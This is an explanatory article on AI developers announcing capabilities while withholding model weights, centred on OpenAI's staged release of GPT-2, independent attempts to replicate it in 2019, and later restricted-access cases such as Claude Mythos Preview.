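# Announcing an AI capability while withholding the model, from GPT-2 to later voice, video and cybersecurity systems

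## What does it mean to announce a capability and withhold the model?

Some AI developers announce what a new system can do but withhold it from the public. They usually cite the risk of misuse. A program that writes convincing text can also write spam, and one that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI set the pattern in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it released in full nine months later. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI later did much the same with voice and video generators. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at breaking into software, and gave it only to selected organisations.

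To announce a capability and withhold the model is to publish evidence that a model has the capability without releasing the model to the public. These are two decisions, and a developer could make either without the other. Most of the disagreement about the practice comes from people judging one decision and forgetting the other.

### What a developer can publish or keep back

A trained model is a very large file of numbers and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. Engineers start with arbitrary numbers, run the program on examples, and have it correct the numbers slightly after each error. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text from 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The final numbers are called the model's weights, or parameters, and developers use their count as a measure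 of the model's size. The largest GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion.

Training a leading AI model costs far more than running it afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the model's weights therefore has the result of that investment, and can run, copy and alter the model without asking permission.

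A developer can withhold a model's weights and still publish almost everything else about it. It can publish test scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 got 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to; the previous record was 63.7%. It can also publish samples of the model's output. Samples persuade more people than scores do, but they are weaker evidence because the developer picks them. OpenAI acknowledged that it chose its GPT-2 samples by hand and that getting a good one took a few tries. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) warns that a developer can show only animals or human silhouettes, from which outsiders learn little about what the system does in general.

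The training code, the training data and a paper describing the method all help someone build a copy of the model. On the day it announced GPT-2, OpenAI published scores, samples, a paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the large model's weights.

A company can also let people use a model without handing it over. The weights stay on the company's servers, and users send requests and get back outputs through a website or an API, an interface for other programs. The company can watch the requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can do none of this with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A hosting site may take the file down, but nobody can recall copies people have already made.

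Each part helps a different kind of outsider most. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps people who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. A scientific insight helps a strong laboratory that was already close to finding it. Code helps less skilled groups, since the strong laboratory could write its own from the paper. Weights help those who could not pay for the training.

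Releasing a model's weights does not make it usable by everyone. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a developer makes available from what people can actually use, citing Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Running it locally takes at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Someone with only a laptop cannot run it locally, but may rent the machines or wait for somebody to publish a smaller version.

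### The forms that withholding takes

The simplest form is indefinite withholding, where the developer describes the model but sets no date or condition for letting anyone else use it. Solaiman's 2023 survey gives two examples, the image generator Imagen and the language model Gopher, both from companies owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

In a staged release, the developer publishes a family of models from smallest to largest and waits between releases to watch for harm. GPT-2 is the standard example. The method depends on no model leaking before its planned release, but leaks sometimes happen. In 2022, Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before it published the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

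Restricted access means that chosen partners can use a model under agreed terms but the public cannot. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose partners look for flaws in their own widely used software and fix them. The idea comes from coordinated disclosure, the security practice of reporting a flaw to those who can fix it before publishing the details. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For the public, it published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that this was the first model card Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling.

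Announcing a withheld model can also turn out to be a preview of a product launch. On 9 June 2026, about two months after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the safeguards Anthropic added, which are meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic gave its existing partners a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.

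Outsiders often cannot tell on the day of an announcement which of these forms is under way. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months; it adopted the term "staged release" in May. The dates therefore matter more than the label. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) proposes recording four for every model: the announcement, the start of hosted use, the publication of weights, and the point at which a given group can use the model in practice. The gaps between them vary widely. OpenAI published GPT-2's largest weights 264 days after the announcement. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted use of Kimi K3 on the day it announced the model, in July 2026, and published the weights eleven days later, but it recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run them.

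### The developer's options

A developer with a finished model has four broad courses open to it.

| Option | Who learns what | Who can do what |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | The developer's staff know. Rivals, defenders and governments do not, unless word leaks. | Only the developer can use the model. |
| Announce only | Everyone learns that the capability exists, plus whatever the developer publishes about the method. | Only the developer can use the model. Rivals can try to build their own. Defenders can prepare, but cannot test against the real thing. |
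| Announce with restricted access | Everyone learns that the capability exists. Partners also learn, by using the model, where it is strong and weak. | Partners can use the model on the developer's terms, and the developer can cut them off. The public cannot use it. |
| Release | Everyone learns that the capability exists and can check the developer's account of it. | With hosted release, anyone the company accepts can use the model under its rules. With published weights, anyone with the hardware can run, copy and alter it for good. |

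Real cases do not always fit one category. Before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, to test for dangerous behaviour. A developer can get expert help this way without first announcing the model publicly.

The table also shows that "open or closed" is too coarse a distinction. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats openness as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree, and separates openness about capabilities from openness about science, code and data. He expects that telling people what AI can do would help governments and the public prepare and supervise better, but may also make competitors race harder.

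### Compared with release, and compared with silence

Whether announcing and withholding did any good depends on what the developer would otherwise have done.

Announcing a capability while withholding the model may delay would-be misusers' access to a comparable model, compared with releasing it. Compared with saying nothing, it may speed up that access, because others learn from the announcement that the capability is feasible, an effect that can be called a feasibility signal. A rival that was unsure whether to pay for a large training run now knows that one has worked. The developer can't undo that knowledge, even though it can still release the weights later.

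Suppose a developer finishes a model in January. Suppose also that a certain fraudster would like to misuse it, cannot build one, and must wait until somebody publishes weights. If the developer releases, the fraudster waits no time at all. If the developer says nothing, a rival gets there unaided and publishes after 24 months. If the developer announces and withholds, the rival starts sooner and publishes after 15. Measured against release, the developer's choice bought 15 months. Measured against silence, it gave away 9. The numbers are only illustrative, but the relation between them is general:

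*wait under silence = time bought against release + time lost against silence*

or here, 24 = 15 + 9. The developer starts with a lead, and the announcement divides it. Someone who looks only at the 15 months will call the decision prudent, and someone who looks only at the 9 will call it reckless. Either verdict is incomplete.

Releasing a model also shows rivals that the capability is achievable, and usually tells them more than an announcement does, so this objection to announcing applies at least as strongly to releasing. If an announcement helps a rival catch up sooner, that brings misuse closer only if the rival releases its model. If the rival also withholds, the race speeds up but fraudsters still have no model to use. And when rivals are already close behind, withholding gains little time and announcing loses little. Anthropic made roughly this case for Mythos, saying that such capabilities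 would soon spread and that the software industry needed time to prepare, which would make a warning more valuable than secrecy.

Withholding a model also affects different people differently. Commey argues that it delays only those who have no other route to the capability, and that there are many other routes: building a comparable model, stealing the weights, buying access through a middleman, or using a competitor's release. A state agency may be delayed by a few weeks and a lone fraudster by a year. For a sense of scale, Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models perform about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is between release dates, though, and does not directly measure how long any particular attacker has to wait.

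Announcing a model while withholding it is easier to compare with releasing it immediately than with keeping quiet about it. Under immediate release, people able to run the model would have it almost immediately, so the delay gained by withholding it is roughly the time until a comparable model becomes available. For GPT-2, that delay was at most 264 days, because OpenAI then published the weights itself. The comparison with keeping quiet is harder because nobody can observe when a rival would have succeeded without the announcement. Evidence for it has to come from what rivals did and from informed guesses.

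The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching the model, partly out of concern about racing between developers. OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect the pace of AI development. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months, and less if it publicised GPT-4 more quietly than it had publicised GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. OpenAI added that quieter publicity has a limited effect, especially when a new capability is easily accessible. These are predictions, not measurements, but they show that OpenAI treated the amount of publicity it generated as a risk.

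Some evidence about rivals supports this. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor in speeding up the development of similar models. Google's AI labs and DeepMind seem to have been slowed by not realising how useful such models were. But OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 through an API, so rivals could see far more than an announcement alone would have shown them. The study also identifies access to computing power as the main obstacle, which an announcement does not remove.

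### Three claims that can all be true

Defenders of the practice say it reduces misuse. Others object that it shows rivals what is possible, and a third group dismisses it as publicity. People often argue as if only one of these views could be right.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus accuses Anthropic of seeking publicity. He points out that the company called the model too dangerous to release, its valuation jumped, and two months later anyone could buy a version with some guardrails. That sequence is accurate, but the later release is also what we would expect if Anthropic meant what it said in April, when it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, called "too dangerous to release" a great way to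 build buzz, but also thought the caution was warranted.

He was right that the two are compatible. Whatever its motive, a company can enjoy the attention, alert its competitors, and still keep a harmful tool for half a year from people who would have used it. But a more widely publicized announcement reaches more rivals and gives them more reason to hurry, which may shorten the delay that withholding was meant to provide. Publicity can therefore weaken the safety case for withholding even when the developer's fear of misuse is sincere.

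## What did OpenAI announce, withhold and later release with GPT-2?

OpenAI, a San Francisco research laboratory that had begun as a non-profit, said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much of its research it published. This was unusual, because AI researchers normally published a paper and released the code, and often the trained model, for anyone to download. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis by Shevlane that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes OpenAI as the only prominent laboratory publicly making a safety and security case for publishing less at the time.

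GPT-2 gave OpenAI a chance to act on its charter. Staff tried out versions of the model during 2018 and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text". A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled people telling him not to release the model before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, he used it to write fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples for his colleagues, who grew more worried.

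Cameron also described withholding as a symbolic act. He and others expected publication rules to matter a great deal within about five years, and thought researchers would not be ready unless somebody started changing publication habits early. OpenAI's staff also wanted to frame the discussion before Google did. In January 2019, Google researchers had described a related system and listed writing long, realistic articles among its possible uses, and OpenAI's staff assumed that Google would publish such work in the usual way. Cameron gave this account in 2020 and had a decision to defend, but it fits what OpenAI wrote at the time.

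### What OpenAI published on 14 February 2019

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. It released only the smallest with its blog post and technical paper, and withheld the larger models' weights, the training data and the training code. The small model came under a standard open-source licence with an added request that users act responsibly and label text they had made with GPT-2. Shevlane doubts that this request was enforceable and knows of no attempt to enforce it.

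*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the GPT-2 technical paper, reported scores for all four model sizes, so readers could see how much ability OpenAI was withholding. The amount depended on the task. One test, LAMBADA, asks a system to supply the last word of a passage when the answer depends on text well before it. The smallest model got 46% right and the larger ones got 55%, 60% and 63%, so only the two largest beat the previous record of 59%. On a test of filling in missing common nouns in children's books, even the smallest model beat the old record, and the two largest were almost level at about 93%.

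The largest model set records on seven of eight datasets used to measure how well a system predicts text, without being trained on them. It also matched or beat three of four comparison systems at answering questions about a passage, without using the test's more than 127,000 training examples. OpenAI conceded that the model's scores on practical tasks such as summarising and translation were still far below the best.

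OpenAI was worried about the text GPT-2 could write. In one sample that Shevlane reproduces, researchers gave the model two sentences about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. It continued the story as a news report, invented a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz to lead the expedition, and gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI estimated that the model produced reasonable samples about 50% of the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. It could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. It sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly or wrote about fires burning under water.

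OpenAI did not define "reasonable", and how useful a 50% success rate is depends on the user. A propagandist who reads every draft can easily discard the bad half. Someone who wants to flood a website automatically must either post the failures or find a way to filter them out.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI listed four misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or money). People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would make it cheaper. For example, it said that further training on Amazon reviews would let the model write reviews with a chosen star rating and product category. It also expected good uses, including writing assistants, translation and better speech recognition.

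OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It noted that biologists and security researchers had long debated what to publish, and hoped that GPT-2 would give AI researchers a case to debate. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work and release it themselves. It claimed only that withholding would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

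OpenAI was therefore trying both to delay misuse and to set a precedent, and withholding a model can achieve one without the other. Withholding stops delaying misuse once somebody else publishes a comparable model, but the precedent can last longer. A developer can also set a precedent by withholding a model that would have done little harm. Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told Shevlane that he expected releasing GPT-2 to have no very bad direct effects. He still supported withholding it as an early step towards caution with more dangerous systems.

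Withholding an AI ability can delay misuse only if people don't already have that ability. Shevlane argues that the resulting focus on new abilities skewed the discussion of GPT-2's dangers. Besides generating text, language models can sort and search large amounts of it, which is useful for surveillance. But GPT-2 was at best slightly better at this than existing models such as Google's BERT, so withholding it would have made little difference. OpenAI focused on text generation because GPT-2 was clearly ahead there, and a reader of its post could easily assume that this new risk was also the largest.

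### How a partial release became a staged one

In February OpenAI gave no schedule for releasing the larger models, so outsiders could reasonably conclude that it would release only the small one. In May it updated its February post, published the second model and named "staged release" as its method. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on GPT-2, presents staged release as the company's choice from the start, although the February version of the post contains no such plan.

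| Date in 2019 | Model released | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A post, a paper, selected samples and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Text generated by all four models, part of the training dataset and a simple detector of GPT-2's output |
| August | 774 million | A first version of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
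| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The final report and a more accurate detector |

The GPT-2 paper and OpenAI's first posts list the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. OpenAI later listed them at 124, 355 and 774 million, and explained in a note published with the code that it had miscounted.

In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter model carried more risk of misuse than the smallest one but substantially less than the largest, and believed that many others could already train something similar. It said it had considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model and how much human help this took. It had looked for evidence of real-world use, asked experts about uses that nobody could observe, and taken account of demonstrations such as the review generator. It had also weighed the demand for beneficial uses, the advice of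 outsiders, and how soon others were likely to build and publish a comparable model.

The list is sensible, but OpenAI did not say how much each factor counted or what finding would make it stop. It acknowledged that it was still uncertain about some of the factors. Its staff were also uneasy. Cameron recalled that a colleague alarmed him in April, a month before the second release, by pointing out that they did not have nearly enough research to make good decisions.

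Staged release also depends on people being able to learn about large models from small ones. Each stage lasted about three months, and Solaiman, the final report's main author, later wrote that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. More time would not have solved the whole problem. OpenAI thought people were more likely to misuse text generators as their output became more reliable and coherent. If so, seeing little misuse of the 355-million-parameter model over the summer is weak evidence about the 1.5-billion-parameter one, since would-be misusers may have found the smaller model too poor to bother with.

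As other developers caught up, withholding GPT-2 gained less time, so the case for release grew stronger even if the model was no safer. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It planned to publish the largest model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change that plan.

OpenAI released the largest model in November. It cited the lack of strong evidence of misuse, and a partner's survey in which readers found the model's text only slightly more credible than that of the model already public. Other developers had by then released larger language models, but OpenAI said it kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. By that point, withholding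 the largest model could do little to delay access to similar capabilities, and the last stage was mainly useful as a precedent.

Developers now commonly release models in steps, though they usually widen access to one model instead of publishing a series of sizes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that seven developers disclose their release stages. Across the industry, the stages before general release can include internal use, testing by trusted outsiders and availability in certain countries.

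### Four partners and the agreement they signed

Before releasing the larger models to the public, OpenAI gave four research groups access to them. Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism examined how extremists might use GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for biases in its output, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model had further training on a specialised subject. OpenAI gave the groups a copy of the model under a legal agreement, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both.

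Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the agreement's terms. A partner could use the model only for internal research on language, and only for purposes OpenAI had approved for that partner. It could not pass the model to anyone else or use it commercially. It had to report its progress every four weeks and submit a written account at the end. The agreement expired when the evaluation period ended, and either side could leave earlier on 30 days' notice. OpenAI strictly limited its own liability, while the partner's was unlimited.

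Partners also had to send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. They could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, a limit meant to stop it from blocking a paper merely for being embarrassing. But the summary names no outside party to decide whether a safety objection was sound, so OpenAI had considerable power over research into its own product. It did allow unwelcome results to be published, including Middlebury's finding that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

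Solaiman and colleagues describe "extensive negotiation" over these arrangements with prospective partners, some of whom never joined. They published a template to help other organisations, but concluded from the experience that no single form of agreement would suit every case.

Most AI researchers got no early access through the programme and had to wait for each public release. Some were offended that journalists had tried the model before they could. Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of the second- or third-largest model. The group could not change how the model selected words, which they needed to do to study how a forger might evade detection, so they built their own model. Shevlane concludes that tight restrictions on access weakened the staged release, because several of the people who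 rebuilt GPT-2 had first wanted to study the original.

OpenAI kept the group small partly because every additional copy of the model was another chance for a leak. Another member of its policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help a great deal with detecting machine-written text, but had no idea how someone might use the model to bring down a government in East Africa. That question required specialists in disinformation, and OpenAI's partners included social scientists. A doctoral student at Berkeley said that if everyone explores a model together, they will all have it by the time they establish that people can misuse it. Giving a few outsiders early access avoids this problem, provided the developer picks the right ones.

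### What OpenAI recommended afterwards

In the final report, Solaiman and colleagues' recommendations to AI developers included creating better frameworks for weighing the benefits of publication against the harms, because they had found both difficult to judge in advance. They also thought people from other disciplines and the wider public should help analyze the benefits and harms of systems with effects outside AI research.

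They also called for better legal and technical arrangements for letting outsiders assess risks. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models under the same terms, much as some genetics projects share data. This would reduce the need for negotiation, but the risk of leaks would still grow with the number of people given access. They also questioned the fairness of sharing models privately, since this most disadvantages researchers who cannot afford to train a large model.

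The recommendation most relevant to withholding was that laboratories should talk to one another before they publish. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that, before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had been unsure whether and how quickly other laboratories would develop and publish similar systems. It had therefore decided to withhold the model without knowing how long this could keep such systems from the public. Even after the announcement, OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far attempts to replicate GPT-2 had got.

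OpenAI explained that such conversations are awkward to arrange because they require people to speak candidly about unreleased commercial systems, and because it was often unclear whom to contact at another organisation. In March 2019 it helped organise a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and research groups. According to Shevlane, the guests disagreed about whether companies should check research for malicious uses before publishing it. One guest, who had recently designed the review process at a major laboratory, left wanting to look into adding such a check.

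### Who should choose the early users?

OpenAI chose its partners itself. A developer that does this can favour people it likes, and those it picks may soften their criticism for fear of losing access. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) proposed that a review board with members from universities, industry and civil society advise on the choice.

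A developer would first publish a call for proposals, listing the available models and the questions it thought most urgent. Researchers would reply with two or three pages on what they hoped to learn, what kind of access they needed and how they would manage the risks. At least three board members, including the developer, would judge each proposal on its scientific merit, importance and treatment of ethics. The board would then recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it.

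The developer would still make the final decision, so this board would be weaker than one that could grant access itself. Liang and colleagues expected companies to take part voluntarily, and thought that a board without developers might get little done. As a safeguard, the public would know whenever a developer overruled the board. Under such a system, Zellers could have asked for the access he needed and had people outside OpenAI consider his case.

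They also wanted developers to set conditions each time they expanded access, such as a minimum period for analysis and a safety standard the model must meet. OpenAI had published a list of considerations for GPT-2, but no such conditions. The board would have handled only researchers' access, so OpenAI would still have decided on its own when to release the model to the public.

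## How hard was it for others to rebuild GPT-2?

About six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two master's students with no previous experience of language models published a model comparable to the largest version. Another student had tried in the spring, with at least as much computing power as OpenAI, but produced a far weaker model.

### Connor Leahy's attempt in Munich

Connor Leahy was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), posted on 6 June, he wrote that he had never used a Transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, before starting the project. He spent about 200 hours on it, mostly in April and May, and 600 to 800 euros on building a dataset, testing his code and running experiments.

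Google paid for most of the rest through TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that lent researchers TPUs, Google's chips for training AI. When Leahy ran short of computing power, he told the programme's staff, who usually gave him what he wanted without a formal application. He ended up with a cluster of 512 TPU cores, which he described as more powerful than OpenAI's machine, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it in about a week. Researchers at the University of Washington put the price of one such core at $0.30 an hour that spring. At that rate, Leahy's week of training would have cost about $26,000.

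Leahy planned to publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. A week after his first post, he announced that he would not release it. He also published corrected test scores in *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019), after OpenAI helped him compare his model with the original GPT-2.

The scores are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts a text. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

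*perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)*

The denominator is the geometric mean of the probabilities. Lower scores are better. A model that was always certain and right would score 1, while one that guessed at random among 50 equally likely words would score 50.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, from Wikipedia articles | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA, the last words of passages from novels | 8.63 | 109.47 |
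| Penn Treebank, mostly newspaper text | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On LAMBADA, GPT-2 typically gave the correct word a probability of about 12%, while Leahy's model gave it less than 1%. Leahy doubted that the text his model generated was even as dangerous as that of the smallest GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February.

Leahy blamed the way he had trained the model. OpenAI had withheld its training code and left some settings out of its paper, so he had to guess them. He was unsure how OpenAI had used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and how it had varied the size of the corrections to the network after each error. OpenAI had apparently used a method called Adam to make those corrections, but Leahy could not fit it into his machine's memory and used another. His training text also differed, because he had collected newer web pages, extracted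 their text with different software and deliberately favoured long documents. He thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but he decided not to try.

Leahy had also misjudged his result. He had let test data mix with training data, used metrics whose math he did not understand, and posted samples from a half-trained version of the model. So for a week, outsiders had reason to believe that a student had matched GPT-2 less than four months after OpenAI announced it.

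### Why Leahy kept his model back

Leahy explained his change of mind in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. According to Solaiman and colleagues, he had talked to other researchers before changing his mind. Salesforce researchers Varshney, Keskar and Socher report in *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) that he shared OpenAI's concern about misuse and cared especially about setting norms for releasing future systems that people could use for good or ill.

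Leahy thought that whether to publish his model still mattered despite its poor scores, because somebody could have continued training it and reached a good model with less computing power than they would need to start from nothing. He also thought that publishing even a weak model would undermine his message. OpenAI's staff had reasoned similarly when they treated withholding GPT-2 as a precedent.

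Before he changed his mind, Leahy had published PrettyBig, a model smaller than the one he withheld but slightly larger than the one OpenAI released in May. By his account, it was the largest GPT-2 model the public could download at the time.

### How two students at Brown succeeded

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model in August, shortly after OpenAI released its third GPT-2 model. They thought OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being difficult to replicate, and they wanted to show that it wasn't. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they built the model almost entirely from material that other people had published.

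Gokaslan and Cohen began by following OpenAI's method for collecting the training text. The GPT-2 paper described how OpenAI had gathered web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and others had voted up. Gokaslan and Cohen took the links with more than three votes from a public archive of Reddit posts and downloaded the pages with a modified version of a public tool. They removed Wikipedia, because several of the tests draw on it, along with pages that were not in English, near-duplicates and very short documents. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its data, so they could not tell whether their filters matched. They published the result as the OpenWebTextCorpus.

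Gokaslan and Cohen also needed an encoder, which splits text into common words and fragments and turns each into a number that the model can process. They used GPT-2's own encoder, which OpenAI had published with the small models because nobody could have run them without it. Whenever small and large models share parts, a staged release gives outsiders some of what they need to rebuild the large one.

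Gokaslan and Cohen adapted their program from Grover, a text generator that the University of Washington group had built on GPT-2's design. They changed the code so that the model would learn to predict ordinary text, as GPT-2 had, but left the training settings almost unchanged. Leahy had to guess at settings like these in the spring, but by August another group had found and published settings that worked well for a model this size.

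Gokaslan and Cohen also got their computing from Google's research programme, and valued it at about $50,000. They said slower training on less convenient machines would have cost much less. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They tried several times to ask GPT-2's creators about details of the model and its tests, without success.

Gokaslan and Cohen gave two reasons for publishing their copy of GPT-2. Other groups could do the same work, so withholding the copy would protect nobody, and a good text generator helps researchers detect machine-written text. The first reason holds only for groups that could find $50,000 worth of computing and two capable programmers. A spammer with neither could not have rebuilt GPT-2, but could use the weights Gokaslan and Cohen released, along with their online notebook for generating text without installing anything.

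The Brown project added little to what OpenAI had just made public. In the Cornell survey that OpenAI cited in November, readers rated the credibility of text from OpenAI's 774-million-parameter model at 6.72 out of 10, and text from its largest model at 6.91. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, still lists the Brown project as a security case, on the grounds that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same.

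### Copies, and models that were coming anyway

Other groups built large text generators in 2019. Some of them were following OpenAI, while others had been heading in that direction already.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Computing | Relation to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | 1.5 billion | Two weeks on 256 TPU cores | Same design, trained on news |
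| Leahy's model, June | A student in Munich | 1.5 billion | About a week on 512 TPU cores | Attempted copy |
| Megatron-LM, August | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | 512 graphics processors | Similar design, much larger |
| OpenGPT-2, August | Students at Brown | 1.5 billion | About $50,000 at cloud prices | Copy |
| CTRL, September | Salesforce | 1.63 billion | Two weeks on 256 TPU cores | Own design, partly inspired by GPT-2 |

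Grover came first. Rowan Zellers's group built it after OpenAI declined to give them the access they wanted. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that writes a news article when a user supplies a headline, outlet, date or author. The group trained it on 120 gigabytes of text from 5,000 news sites. Training the largest version cost about $25,000 and gathering the text cost another $10,000, which they thought real propagandists could easily afford. They reused GPT-2's design, though they had not set out to copy the model, and credited OpenAI's staged release with drawing attention to machine-written disinformation.

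NVIDIA, which makes chips for training AI, wanted instead to show that its method of splitting a model across many processors worked, and tested it on designs like GPT-2's and Google's BERT. *Megatron-LM* (2019) reports that the larger of its two models got 66.5% on LAMBADA, against a previous record of 63.2%. Within about six months of the announcement, NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 that beat it on one of its best-known tests.

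Salesforce, a business software company, published CTRL in full in September. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes the model as the largest language model yet released to the public. Users steer it with control codes. "Horror" produces a horror story, and "Reviews" with a rating produces a product review with that star rating. This made CTRL better suited than GPT-2 to mass-producing fake reviews, one of the misuses OpenAI had worried about.

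Salesforce took the risk of misuse seriously but still published its model. Before the release, its researchers tried to imagine malicious uses and asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review the plan. They added a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and an email address where users could report how they were using the model. They defended openness as a principle of science and argued that voluntary moratoriums by scientists had a poor record of controlling technologies with many uses.

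CTRL's developers cited GPT-2 as an inspiration and trained their model partly on a version of OpenWebText, the public imitation of OpenAI's dataset. But they were also continuing their own earlier research on models that handle many tasks. Salesforce and NVIDIA would probably have built large text generators in 2019 or soon afterward, regardless of what OpenAI did. Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen were copying GPT-2, so they plainly would not have built their models without knowing about it.

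This distinction also matters for OpenAI's count of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August. OpenAI didn't name the groups or say what counted as a replication. Leahy's model had the same number of parameters as GPT-2 but didn't match its abilities, and for a week even he thought it was a success. The count shows that many groups could attempt the work, but it is weaker evidence that their models were as good as OpenAI's.

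### How much time did OpenAI buy?

OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after the announcement, so people who needed published weights waited no longer than that. Brown's version, OpenGPT-2, appeared in August, at most 198 days after the announcement. Withholding the model therefore delayed their access to a similar one by a little over six months. OpenAI then withheld its own model for at least another 66 days, while anyone who wanted a similar one could use OpenGPT-2.

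Even six months overstates the effect, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. It withheld nearly all of the advance from the public for about three months, and a shrinking part of it for the next three.

Better-equipped groups could get a comparable model sooner. Zellers's group had a working model with GPT-2's design and size by May. A criminal organisation or a government with similar staff and $35,000 could presumably have built one by about then without telling anybody. Solaiman and colleagues partly acknowledged this, concluding that staged release mainly affects people with low or moderate skills and resources.

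OpenAI's six-month lead over the public also depended partly on other developers' restraint. At first, the Washington group gave Grover's large versions only to researchers. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published its text generator, HAIM, only in a size that the public already had, and the software company Hugging Face held back some of its own models. If the Washington group had published its largest model in May, OpenAI's lead would have lasted about three and a half months. Grover would have been an imperfect substitute for GPT-2 because it was trained only on news. But misleading news articles came first on OpenAI's list of misuses, and Solaiman and colleagues thought Grover produced believable news more reliably than GPT-2 did.

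None of these figures shows whether OpenAI's announcement made the rival models arrive sooner. For the two copies, it obviously did.

### Which obstacle mattered most?

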